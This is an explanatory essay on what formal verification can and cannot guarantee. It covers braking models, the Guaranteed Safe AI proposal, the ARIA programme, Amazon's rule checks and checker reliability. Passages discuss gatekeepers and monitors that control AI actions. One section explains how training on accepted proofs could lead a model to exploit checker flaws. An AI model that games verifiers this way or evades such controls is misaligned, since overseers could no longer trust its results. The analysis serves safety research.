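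The permitted changes may also be unlike those that occur in use. A slight turn of the camera can alter many pixels by far more than 2/255. One problem set in VNN-COMP covers camera movement, but only shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate distorted versions of an image, so its guarantee holds only for distortions that this network can produce. In a third, a network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and the property to be proved is that another network estimates roughly the same distance from the picture. The proof still succeeds if both networks make the same mistake.

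Specifications can be better when the inputs have a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the aircraft, so experts could write rules for whole regions of the input space. For a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, one property is that the estimate moves in the expected direction when a measurement changes.

For language, such rules are much harder to write. Some of the safeNLP problems test whether a classifier recognises when a user asks a chatbot if it is human. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a small classifier on boxes in this 30-dimensional space, each containing several rewordings of the same question. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties and refuted 647. A refutation may involve numbers that no real sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover rewordings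 that fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the classifier, so the chatbot could still claim to be human even when the classifier recognises the question.

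## From a valid derivation to the world

The Lyapunov proofs for a drone apply only to an approximation of how the drone flies. Every proof about a physical system has this limitation, because it starts from a description of the system and the derivation doesn't test whether that description is right.

### The same proof on a dry and a wet road

If a car brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a, it stops after a distance of

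$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car braking from 20 m/s with a deceleration of 8 m/s² stops in 400/16 = 25 m. A proof assistant can check the derivation, and an engineer might then let the car drive at 20 m/s whenever the road is clear for 30 m. But on a wet road the deceleration may be only 4 m/s², so the car would need 50 m to stop and would hit an obstacle 30 m ahead.

The proof is valid on both roads. It shows that a car decelerating at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops within 25 m, but on the wet road the car doesn't decelerate at 8 m/s². Checking the proof with a second kernel wouldn't help, since every sound checker would accept it.

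The deceleration appears in the theorem, so a reader can ask where the number came from. Something the model leaves out is harder to notice. The formula omits the time before the brakes take effect, and a half-second delay at 20 m/s adds 10 m to the stopping distance.

### Fetzer's argument against program verification

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that because of the same gap, program verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program is a causal model of an algorithm, meant to make a physical machine behave in a certain way. Whether the machine does so depends on physical conditions such as voltage and temperature, which people have to learn about from experience. This objection applies even to a proof that everyone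 has read and found correct, unlike De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's complaint about unread proofs.

The journal later printed an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, which argues that program verification doesn't aim at an absolute guarantee and accuses Fetzer of misrepresenting the field. Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation in a mailing-list post, *Fetzer*. If a program's specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, even on real hardware.

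Ladkin's example refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but only by using a specification that requires nothing of the machine. If a specification requires a particular output, the proof needs a premise such as "this processor executes each instruction as its manual describes", and the evidence for that premise comes from tests and experience.

So Fetzer seems right about what a proof can't do, and the letter seems right that careful verifiers, such as seL4's developers, don't promise it. But Fetzer's argument is a poor reason to give up verification. If processors fail far less often than programs contain bugs, a proof that rules out the bugs is still very valuable. Its value depends on how often the premises fail, which Fetzer's argument doesn't address.

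### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use conditional proofs of this kind to control powerful AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

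- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

For the car, the world model is the braking formula with a value for a, the specification is that the car stops before the obstacle, and the verifier is a proof checker. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect. People call this arrangement a gatekeeper.

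Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the approaches to each part on a separate scale, by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. The table shortens their descriptions. The scales have different lengths, so level 4 in one column isn't comparable with level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
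| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests randomly generated from templates |
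| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic with learned components for human concepts | Fuzzing based on outputs |
| 5 | No model; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing based on internal states too |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
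| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. The proof of the braking formula is short enough for a level 10 verifier, but the car still crashes on the wet road.

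They anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their answers is that an AI system could only be dangerous if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take.

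### Dickson's five limitations

Dickson (2024) describes five obstacles to such guarantees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and expects all five to remain in the near term. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out certain faults in its software, but nobody proved that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

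Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model only has to be accurate, which is easier than being exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps more. For the car, one replaces "a = 8" with "a is at least 4" and proves

$$a\ge 4 \;\rightarrow\; \frac{20^2}{2a}\le 50.$$

This theorem covers dry roads, wet roads and every road in between, but not ice, and it doesn't require predicting which one the car will meet. Martinez Suñe adds, in a comment on Dickson's post, that the specification can contain probabilities, so the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero.

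Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to simulate a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 the state of the art was a simulation of a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann thinks a much narrower calculation would be enough. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in. Because this check overapproximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

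Ammann's calculation avoids simulating a body, but she concedes that the wider system of defences she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. The calculation also addresses only one question. Dickson points out that a sequence might do harm without a virus, for example if someone inserts it into human cells with gene-editing tools. A machine that makes only sequences on an approved list would be much easier to verify, because the proof would be about the machine, leaving people to judge the biology.

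Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that one needs such data only for exact predictions. This is right for the car, because one can establish that its deceleration is at least 4 m/s² without knowing the state of every tyre. It is less clear for a brain, because a model that allows for everything a person might do may be too loose to support a useful proof.

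Dickson and Ammann disagree about whether AI can help in time. Dickson accepts that it will probably speed up the proofs, but doubts that it will speed up the models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft these for experts to audit, much as they already draft programs. Since then, AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs and translating textbook statements into formal language. This supports Ammann only in part, because translation starts from an existing text, while modelling a wet road requires finding out how the road behaves.

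The remaining objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, which could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. This helps, but the buyer must then also trust the hardware's maker. By 2026 she was listing this as an open problem.

### Hatfield-Dodds's criticism

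Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests Python programs on random inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues require only that a model's output meet the specification, so a gatekeeper doesn't have to examine the weights. A model that nobody understands can propose a braking plan in the same way that it proposes a Lean proof. This approach avoids the complaint that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of a model with even a few billion parameters, and that proofs which treat its floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. The work on neural network verification largely supports that complaint for language models.

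Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the proposal only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world, and that this time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least states them where others can inspect them. She considers the approach suitable for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation.

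Moving the problem into a written model seems worthwhile for a power grid, since engineers can compare the model with measurements. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds hardly disagree about open-ended assistants.

At the end of the talk, Hatfield-Dodds argues against the idea of using AI only to produce verified tools. Other developers would still build general systems, he says, and anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying it out. Supporters answer that gatekeepers and regulation should control powerful AI's access to equipment it could misuse. People would have to agree to adopt these safeguards, and a proof can't secure that agreement.

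### What the British programme had shown by 2026

The largest test of the proposal is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that was to develop specialised AI models and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says that general models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the required abilities to arrive without the programme's help. ARIA later also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that events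 had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director. In its revised plan of that month, *Safeguarded AI*, she acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This change favours Hatfield-Dodds's last argument, though it concerns politics and markets more than mathematics.

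The physical applications had made little progress. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. None of ARIA's accounts up to mid-2026 describes an AI system controlling physical equipment under a proved safety bound. ARIA ended that line of work before anyone had tried it at scale, so such a system may still be possible.

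The evidence for verified software is better, but most of it is older. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. In its first cybersecurity call, open until July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build verified components and others to attack them. One early idea was a verified firewall for power and water systems. Such projects avoid some of the modelling problem because programs, unlike roads, have exact rules, but they still depend on assumptions about hardware and what an attacker can do.

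### Turning company rules into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial product with a similar structure, test whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a company's written rules. A customer uploads a document, and the system breaks it into small pieces, translates them into logic and combines them into a set of rules that the customer can edit. When someone asks the chatbot a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same logic. An automatic solver then decides whether the answer follows from the rules.

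AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses an airline as an example. Customers who want to correct the spelling of a name on a ticket must email the airline within 24 hours of buying it. Let h be the number of hours since the purchase, e the claim that the customer used email, and c the claim that the airline accepts the correction. The rule is then

$$c \;\rightarrow\; (e \land h\le 24).$$

Suppose a customer emails after 30 hours and the chatbot answers that it is too late. The solver looks for a case in which the rule holds, e is true, h is 30 and c is true. No such case exists, so the answer follows from the rule.

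Errors can enter at either translation. If the system reverses the implication when translating the document, the rule becomes "anyone who emails within 24 hours gets the correction". The chatbot's refusal after 30 hours then no longer follows, because the reversed rule doesn't cover late requests. If the customer writes "I bought it yesterday morning" and a model translates this as h = 20, the solver gives a correct answer about the wrong case.

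AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* addresses this second problem by warning against rules that require the translation step to compute or interpret a value. It recommends ordinary code for checks such as whether a password meets the requirements. Each variable, such as "hours since purchase", also has a plain-language description, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. The reliability of the logic therefore depends heavily on how well someone writes these descriptions.

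AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". "Up to" suggests a best case, and the claim could mean at least two things. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct. If the system recognises 99% of the correct answers, it approves 891 of them, but it could also approve many of the 100 wrong ones. If 99% of the answers it approves are correct, few errors get through, but it might approve only a small fraction of the 900 correct answers. A customer who wants to prevent wrong answers needs the second figure, measured on their own rules and questions.

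The "provable assurance" promised in the same announcement applies at most to the solver's step. The 99% is an empirical result, and one would expect it to be below 100% when fallible models do the translation. Neither the proof nor the percentage covers the case where a company document is out of date.

AWS provides separate tests for the two translations. Customers can use generated scenarios to check whether the rules allow and forbid the right things, and sample questions with answers to test the translation of conversations. Since November 2025, the system can also generate the sample questions, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). This saves work, but a model may not generate the kinds of question it translates badly, so customers should add real ones. The tests of faithfulness used for mathematical statements would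 also help here, especially a search for small counterexamples.

### Dealing with model error

Engineers can test a model's assumptions before relying on them. If 300 test stops on wet roads all reach at least 4 m/s², engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such stops fall short. This holds only for roads and tyres like those tested. Putting a system into use can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and earlier safety records would then no longer apply.

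A safety margin weakens the assumption so that it fails less often. Assuming braking at 4 m/s² instead of 8 doubles the distance the car must keep clear at 20 m/s. If the driver can see only 25 m ahead, the car has to slow to about 14 m/s. Allowing for ice at 1 m/s² would require 200 m, and a large enough margin would rule out driving altogether. A margin covers something the model omits only if it happens to be large enough.

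Monitoring checks the assumption while the system runs. A car can compare its measured deceleration with the model's prediction and slow down if the two disagree. But if it first detects the ice during an emergency stop, the warning comes too late, because braking at 1 m/s² over 50 m reduces its speed only from 20 to about 17 m/s. The monitor has to use earlier signs, such as low temperature or a wheel slipping under gentle braking.

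A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. In a design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system for as long as a simple backup controller could bring it to safety. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 53 m from an obstacle, and makes a decision every tenth of a second, or every 2 m. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. After two more steps it would be only 49 m away, so the backup takes over after one step, at 51 m, and stops the car 1 m short of the obstacle. The advanced controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof covers only the next two steps and the backup, though it does assume that the brakes can deliver 4 m/s².

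The proof establishes that the car is safe if the assumption holds, and monitoring is useful for detecting signs that it doesn't. A commenter on Ammann's reply objects that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee, which is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed".

A model can also include its own uncertainty. Suppose the car always keeps 30 m clear, so it fails to stop in time whenever the road is wet. If two equally credible sets of weather records give a 10% and a 30% chance of a wet road, a Bayesian model averages them and predicts failure in 20% of emergency stops. If nobody can say how credible either set is, the uncertainty is called Knightian, and a cautious model gives only an upper bound of 30% on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty.

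They also give a simple formula for errors in the model itself. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps and the bound is about 96.5%. After 100 hours it is below 3%, and the proof no longer provides useful assurance, though this doesn't mean the car has probably crashed. Fresh measurements can justify restarting the calculation, which is one reason to verify a system for short periods. ε has to come from tests, and a year-round average would be far too low for a car driving in the rain.

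## Estimating how much doubt remains

A verified result can mislead if the model of the road is wrong, if the formal statement does not mean what its author intended, or if the checker accepted a false proof. Anyone who relies on the result needs an estimate of the combined doubt from all these sources.

### Adding up the doubts

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that, for some verified result, there is a 4% chance that the statement is wrong, a 0.01% chance that the checker accepted a false proof, and a 5% chance that an assumption about the world is wrong. If none of these has happened, the published claim is true. The chance that at least one has happened is at most

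$$4\% + 0.01\% + 5\% = 9.01\%.$$

To see why, suppose that among 10,000 such results, the statement is wrong in 400, the checker errs in one, and the assumption fails in 500. If no result has more than one fault, 901 results are faulty. If some have more than one, the sum counts them more than once, so the true number is lower. This holds whether or not the faults are independent.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains how the total depends on the overlap between the faults. The total is lowest, at 5%, if every result with a wrong statement or a checker error also rests on a wrong assumption. It is 8.81% if the three faults are independent, and highest, at 9.01%, if they never coincide.

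A checker a hundred times better would lower the bound by less than 0.01 percentage points, to 9.0001%, while halving the doubt about the statement would lower it by two points.

The figures in the sum are themselves uncertain. The 4% is close to the rate in Zhang and colleagues' study, where an expert found 3 unfaithful translations among 70 accepted ones. From a sample of 70, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true share is below about 11%. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) shows that doubts about the bounds also add up. If the bounds for the statement and for the world each hold with 95% confidence, their sum holds with at least 90% confidence, again without assuming independence.

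Adding the doubts is useless when they are large. If four components each work 75% of the time, their doubts of 25% add up to 100%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that no better guarantee is possible without further information, because the failures might never overlap, in which case one component would fail every time. Measuring how often the components fail together can narrow the range of possible overall failure rates.

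### When two checkers fail together

Independence matters much more when two checks cover the same fault. Suppose each of two checkers accepts a false proof with probability 10⁻⁴. If they fail independently, both accept it with probability 10⁻⁸. If a shared cause, such as a mistake in the description of the logic that both programmers used, makes both fail with probability 10⁻⁵, the chance that both accept it is about a thousand times higher. A third checker based on the same description wouldn't reduce that chance.

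If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance that both checkers fail can be anything from 0 to 10⁻⁴, and at the upper end the second checker does not reduce the risk. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using this whole range unless someone has shown that the failures are independent.

Two checkers can also fail together without any shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of proofs use a complicated feature of the logic, and each checker errs on 1% of those and never on the rest. Each then has an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁴. Even if they err independently on the hard proofs, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times the product of their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

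$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates of A and B, and θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities on a particular input. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used as the output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the best-known test of whether the versions fail independently.

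The researchers gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an older, heavily tested program.

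Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together in 704 tests, when the published failure rates imply fewer than one such test under independence. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed in all 323 of those tests, although it failed only 936 times in the full million.

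Some students made the same mistake. Part of the task was to test whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot about 180°. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

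The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. It shows that people can't simply multiply the versions' failure rates, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby think the average benefit can be considerable, though its size is hard to estimate for any particular system.

Language models have made extra versions much easier to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again. Programs written by the same model may well contain the same mistakes, so 27 of them could be less diverse than the work of 27 students. Although Lean's checkers have different authors, one of them, nanoda, accepted one of the false proofs that the official kernel accepted in August 2026.

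### Searching until something passes

A failure rate also depends on who chooses the inputs. Suppose one proof attempt in a million hits a flaw in the checker by chance. Over a million independent attempts, the probability of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-\frac1e\approx 63\%.$$

How much this matters depends on how often the search finds a genuine proof. If one attempt in ten produces a genuine proof, only about one accepted proof in 100,000 exploits the flaw. If one attempt in a million does, as might happen with an open problem, half of the accepted proofs exploit the flaw. If the statement is false, all of them do. The checker is the same in all three cases, so a figure such as 0.01% describes the checker and the search together.

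Training that rewards accepted proofs makes each attempt more likely to hit the flaw. Suppose a model hits the flaw once in a million attempts, and training on that success makes similar attempts a hundred times more likely. The next million attempts would then hit it about 100 times. The effect is strongest on problems the model can't solve with a valid proof, because only attempts that hit the flaw earn a reward there. These numbers are also illustrative. For kernels, the starting rate seems to be very low, since Breitner had not seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

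A second checker helps less against a deliberate search for bugs, as the two-bug Collatz "disproof" showed. Developers can make it more useful by keeping it out of training and running it only on final results, so that a model can't learn its faults from the reward.

Selection also affects statements, and probably more strongly. Suppose a pipeline translates 1,000 open problems, 4% of them wrongly. If the prover proves 1% of the 960 faithful statements, that gives about 10 results. Wrong statements are often easier to prove, so it might prove a quarter of the 40 wrong ones, which gives another 10. About half of the announced results would then have a wrong statement. The figure to use in the sum is 50%, not 4%, because readers see only the statements that the prover proved.

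### The probability of perfection

A search can't find a flaw that doesn't exist, so for a simple, verified component it can be more useful to estimate how likely it is to have no flaws than how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby call this the probability of perfection. They define software as perfect if it never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. A correctness proof is strong evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong.

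The idea came from the difficulty of assessing the safety system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system was much simpler and didn't use software, and either system could shut down the reactor.

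Let A be a complex channel that engineers have tested and B a simple one that they have verified. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The bound follows in four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
4. Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on the demand, so it gives no information about whether A fails on this one.

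The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is

$$p_A \times p_B.$$

There is no covariance term, because B's imperfection is a fixed property and doesn't vary with the difficulty of the input.

This bound treats p_A and p_B as known, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in a test, for instance, assessors may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby cover such common causes with a separate probability C, which gives the approximate bound

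$$C + P_A \times P_B,$$

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' own estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making P_B ten times smaller lowers it only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and no improvement to either channel can take it below C.

A 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 is an example of a common cause. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks couldn't send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to requirements that were based on a flawed idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy.

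The bound also applies to proof checkers, with the official Lean kernel as A and con-leche, whose consistency proof Lean has checked, as B. For ordinary proofs, P_A and P_B are both small. Against someone who searches for flaws, it is prudent to set P_A to 1, because in 2026 people found several ways to fool the official kernel. The bound is then C + P_B, so nearly all the protection comes from con-leche.

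### How little data there is

One objection is that nobody knows what numbers to use. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, and say they chose 10⁻² because it is very conservative. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish extremely low failure rates, or the independence of separately written programs at such rates. According to Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), they estimated that testing could take 114,000 years to establish the rate aircraft systems require, one failure in a billion hours.

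The 0.01% figure for the checker in the opening example has the same problem. Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena. Those proofs aren't a random sample of the invalid proofs it will be given, but even if they were, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the kernel accepts less than about 3% of such proofs. Supporting a figure of 0.01% would take about 30,000 randomly sampled invalid proofs, all rejected.

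Rushby's estimates are based on judgement. For a small safety program that experts have verified and thoroughly tested, he considers a probability of about 10⁻⁴ plausible for a wrong formalization, a similar probability for gaps in what the proof covers, and 10⁻⁵ or less for an error in the verification tools. His ranking of these risks still looks right, but his values don't apply to statements translated by a language model, where the measured error rate was hundreds of times higher.

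### The reply from assurance cases

Engineers who have to approve a system without such data often use an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a limited use of numbers in these arguments. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for reasons it might fail, called defeaters. They assign probabilities only after both steps, and these are judgements, not measurements. The probabilities help them compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

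Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger of false precision. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic, while engineers had serious concerns that they hadn't put into numbers. Verbal estimates can also mislead, as when people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how demanding the arithmetic is. They took a small part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components, whether they added the doubts or multiplied the confidences. (They also say that adding is exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when they never coincide.)

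Adding doubts makes every long argument look weak, so Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for general use. It still suits the opening example, where the statement, the checker and the assumption must all be right, but not several pieces of evidence for the same claim, because each piece can reduce the doubt left by the others. If testing leaves 5% doubt and an independent analysis leaves 10%, together they leave only 0.5%.

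Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5% confidence by their confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient. If the latter is 90%, they get 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too pessimistic if the only worry is independence, because the testing evidence would be valid even if the methods were not independent. In that case, it is simpler to use only the stronger piece of evidence.

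Some practitioners count defeaters instead of using probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 7|8 means that assessors have resolved seven of eight defeaters. The count is easy to check, but it doesn't show how much the remaining defeater matters. For a Lean proof, that defeater could be a missing log entry or the possibility that the statement is wrong.

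A rough number can be enough if the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. In the opening example, the 0.01% for the checker is little more than a guess, but if it is a hundred times too low, the total rises only from 9.01% to 10%. If the doubt about the statement is 11%, which the sample of 70 translations can't rule out, the total rises to 16%. Reviewing more statements would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the total more than refining the checker estimate would.
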